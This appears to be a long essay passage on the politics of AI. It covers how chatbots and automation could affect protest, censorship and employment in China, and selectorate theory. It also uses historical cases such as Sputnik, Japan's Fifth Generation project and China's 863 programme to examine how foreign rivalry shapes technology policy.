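AI could weaken a government by revealing what the government wants to hide. Whether this leads to protest depends on whether people also learn that others are angry. Suppose each of 1,000 workers would join a strike if they expected 200 others to join. A chatbot could persuade all 1,000, in separate conversations, that their employer is cheating them, but they might still not strike because none of them would know that the others had been persuaded. One post with hundreds of angry comments could start the strike even if it contained nothing new about the employer.

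Chinese censors seem to think this way. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that the censors cared more about posts that could set off collective action than about criticism of the government. A post can spread for hours before anyone removes it, and Carrozza and colleagues note that people can infer from the removal that something important has happened. But a company that runs a chatbot can filter each answer before the user sees it and record who asked. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already control the content such systems provide to the public.

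A foreign chatbot may not be a reliable way around these controls either. Fortune (2026) describes research in the journal *Nature* suggesting that Chinese propaganda has entered the training data of Western models, although the research does not show that the Chinese government arranged this.

This argument is based on how protests form, not on a direct comparison of chatbots with social media. It applies only to AI that answers questions one person at a time. An AI agent that can write to thousands of people could do much of an organiser's work. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company has a record of its use, and the user can remove the filters. These uses make AI more like a viral post, so a government that fears protest has more reason to restrict them.

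### Jobs and the Chinese labour rulings

Unemployment is a more obvious way for AI to cause unrest. *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes two surveys in which Sheehan asked about a dozen people who advise on Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks. They ranked the effect on jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan calls the surveys very unscientific, but official documents changed in the same direction. China's 2024 AI safety framework referred vaguely to changing views on employment, while the 2025 version predicted a "significant decline in demand for traditional labor".

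Several of Sheehan's contacts traced the change to an episode in Wuhan in 2024, when the technology company Baidu was expanding its driverless taxis. A local taxi firm published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. Two weeks later a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian, and the subject became one of the most discussed on Chinese social media. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by booking rides and cancelling them, but he could find no record of it. If they did, that would explain why a brief online argument had so much influence, since the Party watches closely for collective action.

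The concern seems to have reached senior officials. Semafor, a news outlet, relays a Wall Street Journal report that a vice premier was "shaken" when China's largest employers described what AI might do to their workforces. The government's AI+ programme called for assessments of the risk to employment, and a national standard later explained how to do them, but companies did not have to comply. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised measures on AI and jobs, but two months later Sheehan had seen nothing concrete.

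Courts and arbitrators have gone further. An employee named Zhou checked the quality of AI-written sentences at a technology company in Hangzhou, according to Caixin Global (2026). When AI took over the work, the company offered him a lower position and fired him when he refused it. eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that the city's intermediate court upheld a lower court's decision against the company. The court published the case on 28 April 2026, just before International Workers' Day. It found no downsizing or operating difficulties, and nothing that made it "impossible to continue the employment contract", according to the ruling quoted in Fortune (2026). Jungco (2026), in *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings*, puts the compensation at more than 260,000 yuan, or about $38,000.

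An arbitrator in Beijing had already reached the same conclusion about a worker named Liu, whose manual data work AI had replaced. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract when the circumstances behind it change, but the change must be unforeseeable and outside the employer's control. Installing AI is the employer's own decision, so it doesn't qualify.

The rulings do not stop automation. A company can retrain or reassign its staff, leave vacancies unfilled, or cut jobs when it is in real difficulty. Sheehan guesses that the authorities want to slow the transition and gain time. They did something similar for delivery drivers, who had been breaking traffic rules to meet the deadlines set by the strictest algorithms. ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* describes rules that made the platforms loosen their time limits and keep drivers' earnings above the minimum wage. In both cases companies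 kept the technology and bore more of its cost. Larger payments to people who lose their jobs look less likely, because Xi has warned against the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism".

Job loss from AI has so far frightened Chinese officials more than it has weakened them. *Lawfare*, a publication on law and security, attributes their concern to a tacit bargain in which citizens accept one-party rule in return for rising living standards. AI could strain that bargain. Youth unemployment is already close to 17%, according to the magazine *Asterisk*, and the desk jobs that educated young people want are among the most exposed. But *Asterisk* also describes a society that has learned from earlier upheavals that adapting is the only permissible response, so people take up AI even though they expect to lose jobs to it.

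### Rulers who misread their own data

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could harm autocrats by making them overconfident, whereas the historian Yuval Harari had argued that machine learning would let dictators turn their concentration of information into an advantage. In the paper's account, officials whose careers depend on the figures they report will falsify them, citizens will hide their opinions, and a model trained on the resulting data will repeat the errors. Democracies have biased algorithms too, but journalists, courts and political opponents can expose them. Autocracies have fewer such checks, so an error can feed into the next round of data and grow.

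The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes how Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to detect sensitive content. People who have lived with censorship avoid dangerous language, so a model trained on their posts has few examples of what they would say in a crisis. More of these posts hardly improved the model, but uncensored posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved it considerably. Censors therefore benefit from free speech abroad, though it is an imperfect source because people outside China discuss different things.

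Prediction is difficult even with honest data, because few people are planning a revolt. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) imagine a 99% accurate system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged would be a threat. The police could investigate everyone flagged and create new grievances, or set a higher threshold and miss real threats.

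Facial recognition can work while predictive policing fails because matching a face is much easier than predicting behavior. Police who already have a suspect's picture need only find the same face again, whereas predictive policing requires them to judge what an unknown person will do.

Officials can also misuse a system that works. In 2022, during a run on rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. Anyone in Beijing reading those codes would have seen a risk of infection instead of a financial scandal. In Iran, AI-equipped street cameras did not prevent millions of people from protesting in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the government's survival to extreme violence, which may have killed more than thirty thousand people.

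Bad data may do less damage than *Spirals of Delusion* suggests. The Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949, often with very poor information, and it noticed the public's anxiety about AI and jobs within about two years. Censors learn what people are angry about because they have to read posts to remove them. The danger is greatest for opinions that people never post, which are hard for anyone to measure.

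### Whom a leader has to satisfy

Whether any of these effects changes policy depends on who suffers from them. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), distinguishes two groups. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The winning coalition may be about half the voters in a democracy and a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

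A leader can reward the coalition with private benefits, such as contracts and jobs, or with public ones that reach everybody. Suppose a government has 100 million yuan to spend on AI. It could give contracts to coalition members, or buy a medical system worth 1,000 yuan to each citizen. If the budget is B, the coalition has W members and the public benefit is worth v per person, members prefer the contracts when B/W is greater than v, which here means when the coalition is smaller than 100,000. In a coalition of 2,000, each member would receive 50,000 yuan in contracts. In a coalition of 10 million, each would receive only 10 yuan, so members would prefer the medical system.

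Members of a small coalition also stay loyal because they have a lot to lose by changing sides. If a challenger takes over and picks new supporters from the selectorate, a current member's chance of being among them is roughly W/S. With a coalition (W) of 2,000 and a selectorate (S) of 200,000, that is 1%, compared with about 50% for a voter in a two-party democracy.

A leader with a small coalition should therefore favour AI whose profits go to supporters and whose burdens fall on outsiders. Police surveillance fits because the contracts enrich friendly firms and the technology restrains everyone else. Surveillance may also reduce the number of people the leader depends on. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits were hired for desk work. A leader with a large coalition should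 favour AI that benefits many people, and should be more careful with AI that puts many people out of work.

The theory fits the Chinese labour rulings badly. Zhou and Liu belonged to no winning coalition, so a leader who answers to a few thousand people should not care whether they are fired. Such a leader should not care about ordinary complaints either, yet Lawfare cites experiments in which Chinese local governments answered 36% of queries, compared with 22% in the United States. The theory can explain this only if leaders also face the danger of revolt by outsiders who can't vote them out. Outsiders then gain influence when they can act together, as the taxi drivers in Wuhan may have done.

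### Voters, firms and courts

Elected leaders face the same kind of calculation, but about votes rather than unrest. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, while slightly under half thought it highly important to compete with China.

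The poll gives little sign that voters had changed federal policy by early October. President Trump still opposed slowing AI down, arguing that China would gain an advantage, although 67% of adults disapproved of how he handled the issue. The discontent dated back to at least February, when Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who said so at 63%, with slightly different answer choices.

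Selectorate theory may explain why such a large majority had so little effect. In the theory, voters punish a leader by moving to a rival who offers something better, but few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI, so unhappy voters had no clear alternative. Opinion should matter more once a party adopts the issue, or where candidates already differ on something specific. Data centres were prominent in several major races before the November midterms, and the first electoral effects may appear there.

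Leaders of the firms building frontier AI models were calling for a slowdown, which voters also wanted. If federal rules become stricter, it will therefore be hard to tell whether voters or executives caused the change. Trump's resistance to both groups is easier to explain by rivalry with China than by a desire to stay in power, at least if the reason he gave was the real one.

Elected governments also want surveillance. During mass protests by young Indians over leaked exam papers, police used vans with 360-degree cameras and facial recognition to compare the crowds with their databases, according to the Human Rights Foundation's newsletter. Activists are contesting this in two court cases, one before the Delhi High Court. The Indian courts may have to protect citizens from the police, which would be a much stronger limit on the government in power than the Hangzhou court's decision to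 protect a worker from a company.

### What a government would promote and what it would restrict

If political survival drives policy, we would expect governments to classify AI by how it affects their supporters and opponents. The table lists the predictions for both kinds of government.

| Use of AI | Small coalition | Large coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition for police | Promotes it | Buys it, within limits set by courts |
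| Public chatbots | Promotes them with political filters | Promotes them, with rules on harms that voters notice |
| Agents that can contact many people | Restricts them until it can monitor them | Allows them, with rules on fraud and abuse |
| Automation at work | Promotes it, but slows dismissals if unrest seems likely | Promotes it if the gains are wide, and otherwise compensates workers or slows it |
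| Medicine and public services | Promotes them if they enrich supporters or calm the public | Promotes them |

One general-purpose model can serve all five uses, so a government that wants some of them and fears others can't separate them by model. It has to control who runs the models and what they may do. This favours rules on companies and services over limits on training.

The Chinese government's tolerance of open-weight models is a hard test of these predictions, because anyone can remove the models' filters. The government may have judged the domestic risk to be small, since the largest models need more computing power than most people own. If it accepts the risk for the sake of foreign users, as Schaefer's argument implies, then staying in power at home explains only part of its policy.

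## Threats from abroad: historical evidence

Foreign competition may explain policies that political survival at home does not, such as China's tolerance of open-weight models. Researchers can now use two centuries of data to test Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that a threat from abroad can push a ruler to adopt a technology that is dangerous at home. Countries have adopted new technology faster when power was spread more evenly among states. How any single government will respond is much harder to predict, and several famous technology programmes began because a government wrongly believed a rival was ahead.

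### Why rivalry between states speeds adoption

Most countries get most of their technology from abroad, so their governments influence technology more by admitting or blocking foreign inventions than by sponsoring inventors. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad (2021) think the distribution of power among states is a large part of why many countries adopted many technologies quickly in some decades and slowly in others.

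In the model, a government chooses how strongly to support a new technology. Consumers want the technology, established firms want protection from it, and both reward a government that sides with them. The country may then get into a dispute with another state. A much weaker side backs down, but if the two are close in strength, neither does, and better technology can decide the outcome.

Close disputes are more common when states are more equal in power. Suppose a dispute is close when two states are within one unit of strength of each other. If the strengths of possible rivals are spread uniformly over four units, half of all disputes will be close. If they are spread over eight, only a quarter will be, and a small gain in strength will change the result half as often. Governments therefore have more reason to support the technology when power is more equal. They also meet less opposition,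 because established firms don't want their country to lose a conflict either.

To measure the concentration of power, Milner and Solstad use a standard index built from each state's share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel output, and energy use:

√[(Σπ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Here π is a state's average share and n is the number of states. The index is 0 when all states are equal and 1 when one state has everything. With four states, shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give an index of 0.6, while shares of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% give about 0.35. The real index stayed between 0.22 and 0.42 over roughly the last two centuries.

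The study follows twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors, electricity and computers, in nearly 160 countries. It measures the yearly change in the amount of each technology per person, such as kilometres of railway track. Milner and Solstad stop following a technology once the leading country begins to abandon it, so that a country that sends fewer telegrams after telephones arrive does not appear to be falling behind. Their main test uses 82,567 observations, each for one technology in one country in one year.

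When the index was one standard deviation lower (0.24 instead of 0.28), adoption ran at about 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%. Over twenty years, a country would end up with 2.3 times as much of a technology per person at the slower rate and about three times as much at the faster one. This effect was larger than that of civil war, foreign war or a comparable change in democracy. It grew by about a fifth when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict. That supports their explanation, since a general economic boom would have spread televisions as well as trucks.

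The result is less firm than the number of observations suggests, because the index has only one value a year for the whole world. The test therefore rests on 188 years, and neighbouring years resemble each other. Milner and Solstad also ran the test on the 188 yearly averages, where the index alone accounted for about 40% of the variation in adoption. Changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. When their *Online Appendix* takes the previous year's adoption into account, however, the immediate effect shrinks to about a fifth of its size, leaving an influence that builds up over years. Other slow changes, such as the growth of trade, could be responsible for part of that influence.

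### What a world with two AI leaders would look like

Milner and Solstad try to explain worldwide waves of technology adoption, not invention, why one country adopts faster than another, or why one technology spreads faster than the rest. They warn that their theory may fit poorly where the owners of a technology try to keep it from others. Their examples are missile guidance and chipmaking machinery, which frontier AI depends on.

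The index does not measure the concentration of AI either. It is based on population, soldiers and steel, so it could show power as evenly balanced while American and Chinese companies built nearly all the frontier models. An analysis of AI can therefore use the study's reasoning but not its estimates.

By that reasoning, the two leaders should feel strong pressure from each other, because they are close enough for a modest advance to matter. A country far behind both has less to gain, because buying more AI would help it against its neighbours but would rarely change the outcome of a dispute with Washington or Beijing. Two leaders may also find it easier to agree on keeping a technology from everyone else. Milner and Solstad note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology. During the Cold War, worldwide adoption of the twenty technologies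 was about 1.8 percentage points a year slower than the index and their other measures would suggest.

Competition between two great powers therefore doesn't have to set off a wider rush for a technology. But AI has so far spread differently from nuclear technology. Chinese companies give strong models away, and the two governments have agreed on a dialogue but not on any joint limit to what they supply. This is consistent with Milner and Solstad's argument, since suppliers who compete for customers spread a technology faster than suppliers who collude.

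### When is a threat enough?

In *The Politics of Innovation*, the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor argues that the balance between foreign threats and domestic rivalries determines how well a country does in science and technology. New technology redistributes wealth and power, so the losers use politics to slow it down. Leaders overrule the losers when they fear foreigners more than they fear one another, a condition Taylor calls "creative insecurity". Innovation then serves defence directly or earns the foreign currency to pay for essential imports.

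In the lecture *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?*, Taylor (2018) listed signs of whether foreign threats or domestic tensions dominate in a country. Foreign threats probably dominate if it has a recent history of external conflict and imports much of its food and energy. Strikes, inequality and a recent civil war suggest that domestic tensions do. Countries nearer the foreign-threat end of his scale generally had higher innovation rates between 1970 and 2010, and the fastest risers included Taiwan, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and Finland. Taylor also lists twenty lasting democracies, from Botswana to Norway, that did not become leading innovators, which counts against the view that good institutions are sufficient for innovation. His scale is less convincing, because a country with few strikes and low inequality might innovate more for reasons unrelated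 to foreign threats.

Doner, Ritchie and Slater (2005) argue in *Systemic Vulnerability and the Origins of Developmental States* that developmental states emerge only when three conditions occur together: danger from abroad, a restive population, and too little easy revenue to buy that population off. Rulers in this position have to make the economy more productive to pay for both soldiers and schools. After the Second World War, the governments of South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore feared both attack and popular discontent, and none had a major export commodity. They shared wealth through rural development and education, and built agencies that could plan with private firms and monitor them. The rulers of Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines never faced all three pressures together, and they kept power with far less effort.

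Taylor expects unrest at home to hold technology back, while Doner and colleagues think rulers often need that pressure to develop it.

| Situation | Creative insecurity | Systemic vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign danger, calm at home, little revenue | Strong push | Weaker push, because rulers need not share wealth |
| Foreign danger, unrest at home, little revenue | Push only if the foreign danger is greater | Strongest push |
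| Foreign danger, unrest at home, oil or other easy revenue | Push only if the foreign danger is greater | Weak push, because rulers can buy support |
| Unrest at home, no foreign danger | Stagnation | Weak push |

The two theories also explain somewhat different things. Taylor explains innovation rates, while Doner and colleagues explain how states acquire capable institutions, and a government with excellent agencies could still choose the wrong technology.

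### The Crimean War and the American ships

In October 1853 war broke out between Russia and the Ottoman Empire, and Britain and France soon joined on the Ottoman side. Sweden did not fight, but the war affected its railway policy. For more than 25 years its parliament had rejected state funding for railways, and opponents had warned, among other things, that trains would spread cholera. Soon after parliament met again in November 1853, it decided on large public investments in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Everyone involved had already known for years that trains could carry troops, but the war made defence more urgent. By the early 1870s railways were taking almost 15% of government revenue.

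A war between great powers explains Sweden's sudden vote better than a gradual change in the world's distribution of steel and soldiers does, though Milner and Solstad use Sweden to illustrate their theory. Their index had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845, which by their own estimate would have raised adoption by less than half a percentage point a year.

Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856. In 1853, the year the war began, American warships arrived in Tokyo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. *Reforming States, Agricultural Transformation, and Economic Development in Russia and Japan, 1853–1913* (Cohen, 2018) compares what followed in the two countries. Both were poor farming societies. In each, income per person was roughly $860 (in 1990 prices) when usable estimates begin and had reached about $1,400 by 1913.

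The Russian government freed the serfs in 1861 and extended its railways from 6,800 to 22,400 kilometres between 1868 and 1878. But it left much of the countryside under a system that gave peasants land outside the market. Cohen finds that farming advanced on the western and southern edges of the empire and stagnated in its old centre. In the Central Black Earth and Volga regions, grain output per rural resident peaked in the 1870s, then fell by more than 17%. In *New Russian Economic History*, Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich judge that the tsar's liberal reforms "came too late and did too little".

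Russia fits the theory of Doner and colleagues poorly. It had lost a war to foreign powers, its peasants were restless and its treasury was exhausted, so its rulers should have shared wealth with the people they feared. But when the government created local assemblies in 1864, peasants got fewer seats in districts where unrest had been more frequent. Taylor's theory fits better. The government wanted railways for its army, and fear of its own peasants limited how far it went with other changes. Even so, an analyst in 1856 would have struggled to tell whether the government feared foreign powers or its own peasants more.

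Japan is hard to reconcile with Taylor's theory. The men who overthrew the shogun in 1868 came to power through a civil war, and they faced a large samurai rebellion in 1877. Domestic tension was high by Taylor's own signs, yet the new Meiji government moved quickly. It abolished the feudal domains in 1871, and from 1873 its land tax gave every plot an individual owner and a cash value. Landlords could now enforce rents that villages had previously softened, and farmers had to produce for the market to keep their land. Rice output rose by 1.2% a year from 1880 to 1910, although rice was not an export and used no imported technology. Japan does not fit systemic vulnerability very well either, because the government had helped the landlords more than the restive poor.

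Acemoglu and Robinson's model offers a simpler explanation for Japan, in which new rulers adopt innovations because they have no established position to lose. On this view, the American ships mattered mainly because they helped bring down the old government. Russia's dynasty survived and kept more of the old order.

A foreign threat also explains why governments decided to industrialise better than it explains how far they got. Acemoglu and Robinson compare industrialisation per person on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. Between 1860 and 1913, Russia rose from 8 to 20 and Japan from 7 to 20, while Italy rose from 10 to 26 and Germany from 15 to 85. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) point to a more practical step in Japan, where the Meiji government put vast amounts of foreign technical knowledge into written Japanese. Only afterwards did the country's advantage shift to the industries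 that could use that knowledge.

### Sputnik and the end of nuclear secrecy between allies

The United States came out of the Second World War as the only nuclear power and tried to stay that way by law. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Harry Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave a federal commission control of fissile material and made it a serious crime to pass on weapons secrets. The act was domestic regulation, but it also shut out Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Most members of Congress didn't know that Franklin Roosevelt had promised Winston Churchill full cooperation after the war. Britain built its own bomb alone and tested it in October 1952.

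On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower within a week and went to Washington later that month. On 25 October the two leaders announced that their countries would combine their efforts, and Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law. On 8 November Britain tested a true hydrogen bomb, with a yield of 1.8 megatons.

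Sputnik made Congress willing to reconsider sharing nuclear secrets, and developing a hydrogen bomb made Britain eligible to receive them. The amendment that Eisenhower signed on 2 July 1958 allowed the transfer of weapon designs only to an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own. The American and British governments signed their agreement the next day. France, which did not test a bomb until 1960, got no comparable help. American policy had moved from secrecy towards building a bloc, but Britain was the only other member, and the United States maintained secrecy towards everyone else.

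Both leaders had wanted something like this before Sputnik. British governments had been trying to reverse the 1946 act since it passed, and Eisenhower had agreed in March 1957 to base American missiles in Britain, partly to repair relations after the Suez crisis. At home, supporters of federal money for education also used Sputnik to get what they already wanted. After years of failing to get a bill through Congress, in September 1958 they obtained the National Defense Education Act, worth about a billion dollars over four years. Congress had made one important change to loosen nuclear rules before Sputnik, when it let private companies build and run reactors in 1954.

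The Soviet Union led in large rockets but did not have the lead in missiles that Americans feared. Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that showed no rush to deploy missiles, but he could not publish the evidence, and official estimates for the coming years were alarming. In September 1961, American intelligence used satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States had.

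### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

At an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981, Japanese officials and engineers presented a ten-year plan for a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason with stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry opened an institute for the project in April 1982, and the government eventually spent about 54 billion yen ($400 million) on it. Foreigners could see only a list of goals, but they took the plan seriously because the same ministry had organised joint research that helped Japanese firms overtake American ones in memory chips.

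Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued in a 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*, that Japan's computing programme was cause for alarm. Feigenbaum was an authority on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning, and had co-founded two companies in the field. In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published its plan for Strategic Computing. It expected to spend $600 million over the first five years, and promised the armed forces a driverless vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system for managing naval battles. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had already been seeking much more money for this kind of research, and the Japanese programme gave Congress a reason to provide it.

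Computer companies had an older complaint about antitrust law. Competing firms that did research together could be sued for three times the damage they caused. The National Cooperative Research Act of October 1984 required courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture before condemning it, and limited damages to the actual harm for firms that had notified the government. A group of American computer and chip companies had founded a joint laboratory, MCC, two years earlier, and the Justice Department had said it would not object. President Ronald Reagan's administration also preferred lighter antitrust enforcement on principle and had dropped a thirteen-year-old case against IBM in January 1982. The act therefore confirmed a change that was already under way, but it is still a clear example of a government citing a foreign rival's technology as its reason for relaxing a domestic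 rule.

Japan never gained the feared lead in intelligent computers. Japanese researchers built working parallel machines, but ordinary processors improved so fast that few customers wanted specialised ones, and in 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone. Strategic Computing also fell well short of machine intelligence, and DARPA moved the effort towards faster general-purpose computers. The Japanese lead in memory chips was real and did much more commercial damage. The American government responded belatedly in 1987, when it agreed to put about $100 million a year into Sematech, a consortium of chip makers that relied on the 1984 act.

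Officials in the early 1980s could have told these two leads apart, because market shares in memory chips were public and the intelligent computers were still only planned. The plan was more frightening, perhaps because nobody could yet tell how far it would get.

### Star Wars, Eureka and the 863 programme

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, was a research programme for which the administration wanted about $26 billion over its first five years. It threatened the Soviet Union, but also the industries of America's European allies. If the money produced better lasers, chips and software, their companies would fall further behind, and their best engineers might leave to work on American contracts. In March 1985 the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger,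 invited America's allies to take part and asked for an answer within sixty days.

President François Mitterrand's government answered in April with a proposal for a European research programme called Eureka. Ministers from 17 countries founded it in Paris on 17 July 1985. The French government had been urging European countries since 1983 to pool civilian research, and the European Community had already started a large computing programme, so Weinberger's invitation sped up an argument France was already having with its neighbours. Mitterrand promised a billion francs, but Eureka had no central fund, and each government paid for its own companies. Britain and West Germany joined Eureka and also signed agreements to take part in the American programme, so their governments evidently saw no need to choose a bloc.

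Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun were senior scientists who had worked on China's nuclear weapons and satellites. On 3 March 1986 they wrote to Deng Xiaoping that China must follow the new wave of strategic technology, citing the American Strategic Defense Initiative and Europe's Eureka programme. Deng approved two days later and asked for a quick decision. The resulting programme took its name, 863, from the year and month of the letter, and the leadership set aside 10 billion yuan for fields including biotechnology, space, lasers, automation and information technology.

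The letter came from members of a research establishment that had been losing money and status because Deng had put the civilian economy ahead of the armed forces. A foreign military programme gave them a strong argument for public money. The plan combined military and civilian research but gave the civilian side precedence, so the old priorities did not return. Its computing branch was at first interested in intelligent machines like those Japan was trying to build. The centre in charge, whose engineers had the advantage of having watched Japan's attempt, chose more conventional parallel computers, and its first Dawning machine appeared in 1993.

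American missile defence was far from working in 1986. A panel of the American Physical Society publicly reported in 1987 that laser and particle-beam weapons needed at least another decade of research before anyone could tell whether they were feasible. The United States never deployed the shield that Reagan had described. But China did lag behind in civilian technology, and the 863 programme would have made sense even if Reagan had never given his speech. A false alarm can lead to a reasonable policy when it draws attention to a real weakness.

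### Shocks that changed little

Historians write about these examples because they all ended in a new law or programme, so a list of them will always suggest that foreign advances move governments to act. Milner and Solstad avoid this problem by including quiet years and countries that did nothing, but their averages don't explain why one shock leads a government to act and another doesn't. To explain that, we need cases of foreign threats that governments had every reason to respond to and mostly did not.

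The best comparison under the same American law is the Soviet Union's first atomic bomb test, on 29 August 1949, which came years before many American officials had expected it. Militarily, this was a greater shock than Sputnik, since it ended the monopoly that the 1946 act was supposed to protect. That autumn, American and British officials discussed resuming nuclear cooperation. In February 1950 British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union while working on the bomb, and the talks collapsed. Congress allowed only narrow exchanges in 1951. Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb, so the shock changed development policy but left the rule against sharing almost unchanged.

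The foreign danger was no clearer in 1957 than in 1949, but Britain's position had changed. It soon had its own hydrogen bomb to bring to the exchange, and the Fuchs case was seven years old. This suggests that a shock has more effect on building alliances when the partner has something to offer and looks safe to trust.

The Soviet Union also reacted weakly to Star Wars, although it was the country most directly threatened. Its leadership approved a large package of research on missile defence and space weapons in 1985, but much of the package consisted of projects already under way, and little of it reached deployment. Soviet scientists had argued that extra warheads and decoys would defeat an American shield at a fraction of its cost. The Soviet Union could accept that advice because it had thousands of warheads. China had far fewer, but its 863 programme was not an attempt to build a comparable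 shield either.

The longest delay was in nineteenth-century China. British forces defeated the Qing empire in 1842, but the court did not begin to build modern arsenals and shipyards until the 1860s, after another defeat and a vast civil war. Industrialisation per person fell from 4 to 3 between 1860 and 1913 on the scale that Acemoglu and Robinson use. Taylor would blame the danger at home, which fits this case well. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018), in *Geopolitics and Asia’s little divergence*, also point to China's size, arguing that Western pressure pushed small states clearly towards central control and modernisation but made conflicting demands on large ones.

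Like their counterparts in Qing China, reformers in the Ottoman Empire, Egypt and Iran tried to remedy their countries' weakness, but *State Capacity & the Sino-Japanese Divergence* (Pseudoerasmus, 2014) points out that only Japan transformed its institutions and achieved sustained growth. Rulers in all these places could see the threat, and officials such as Li Hongzhang in China wanted to respond. *State building for future wars* (Taliaferro, 2006) explains such differences partly by a state's ability to draw resources from its own society. A government that can't raise taxes or enforce its decisions may understand the danger it faces and still be unable to act on it.

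The governments that responded successfully during the Cold War had that capacity, and they also had people with a plan ready. Macmillan, Kahn, Mitterrand and the four Chinese scientists had all wanted the policy before the shock arrived. A similar test for AI would have to list the foreign advances that alarmed each government, such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1, before looking at what the government did, and include the alarms that led to no new policy.

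## Confidence, economic weakness and China's changes of course

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed Chinese leaders that their country had fallen behind in AI. Just over two years later, DeepSeek's R1 model gave them reason to think it had caught up. Singer and Sheehan (2025) use these two events in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* to explain why Chinese AI policy changes direction. They argue that the government loosens its control over technology companies when it feels behind and the economy is weak, and tightens it when it feels strong. Because the theory is about what leaders believe, a mistaken belief should have the same effect as a correct one.

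Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods: 2017 to early 2020, early 2020 to late 2022, late 2022 to early 2025 (from ChatGPT to DeepSeek), and early 2025 onward.

### Heavy investment and few rules, 2017 to early 2020

In July 2017 China's State Council published a national plan to make the country one of the world's main centres of AI innovation by 2030. The economy was growing by about 6.5% a year, but officials believed China was still catching up with the United States. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the work, and the Cyberspace Administration had only a marginal role.

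The plan worked mainly as a signal. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan calls this kind of policy "call-and-response" because the leadership names a priority and officials who want promotion look for something to do about it. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into a venture fund for AI. A district police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people through security cameras. Many such projects were wasteful, but together they brought money and talent into the industry. China's share of the world's equity investment in AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, ahead of the American share of 38%. Since the plan appeared halfway through 2017, it can explain only part of that jump.

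Singer and Sheehan attribute the lack of rules to the belief that China had to catch up. Officials may also have had little they wanted to regulate. They thought of AI as a set of separate tools, such as speech recognition and industrial automation, some of which helped the police. The Party began to worry only towards the end of the period that recommendation algorithms would determine what people read and that deepfakes would make false recordings convincing.

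### The crackdown, 2020 to late 2022

By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and China published more AI research than any other country. Many in the Party believed China had caught up with the United States in important areas, or even overtaken it. Economic growth fell to 2.3% in the first year of the pandemic but recovered to 8.4% in 2021. Singer and Sheehan think the combination of technological confidence and economic recovery made the leadership willing to confront the technology companies. Regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. The government also destroyed most of the for-profit tutoring industry.

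The Cyberspace Administration took over as the main regulator of AI and wrote two sets of rules. The first, in force from March 2022, made companies register their recommendation algorithms and let users turn off personalisation. The second, in force from January 2023, covered deepfakes and other synthetic media, and required labels and real-name registration.

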